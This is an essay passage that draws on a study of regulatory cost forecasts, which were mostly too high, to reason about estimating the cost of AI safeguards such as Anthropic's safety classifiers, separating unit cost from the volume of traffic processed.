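Governments have been forecasting the cost of safety measures for much longer than AI companies have. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 regulations, mostly environmental and workplace rules, with later assessments of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 regulations and too low for only 3.

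This is a weaker reason to distrust high estimates than it seems, because forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate for rules from the two main American agencies in the study, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. The totals were too high largely because the rules led to less change than regulators expected. For example, some companies didn't comply, or the starting level of pollution was different from what regulators had assumed. Where forecasts of unit costs were too high, unexpected innovation was often a reason, especially for rules that gave companies a financial incentive to find cheaper methods.

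The distinction between unit cost and quantity is also useful for safeguards. Running Anthropic's large classifier on a given amount of text became two to three times cheaper, while the share of traffic it had to process fell about 18-fold. Someone who predicted the cost per token perfectly in 2025 would still have greatly overestimated the total cost if they assumed the classifier had to process all traffic.

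Harrington and colleagues' results don't provide a correction factor for AI. Half of the regulations in their study cost less than expected, but that doesn't justify halving the 23.7%. AI safety techniques could even cost more than expected, as the exchange classifier's extra cost suggests. The study's sample also included only rules that someone had later assessed.

Regulations also differ from voluntary safeguards in that companies have to comply even if the forecast cost was alarming, so economists can later measure the actual cost. A developer who believes a voluntary safeguard is too expensive can choose not to build it. Developers who underestimate the cost will find out when they have to pay it, but an overestimate may never come to light because the safeguard doesn't get built.
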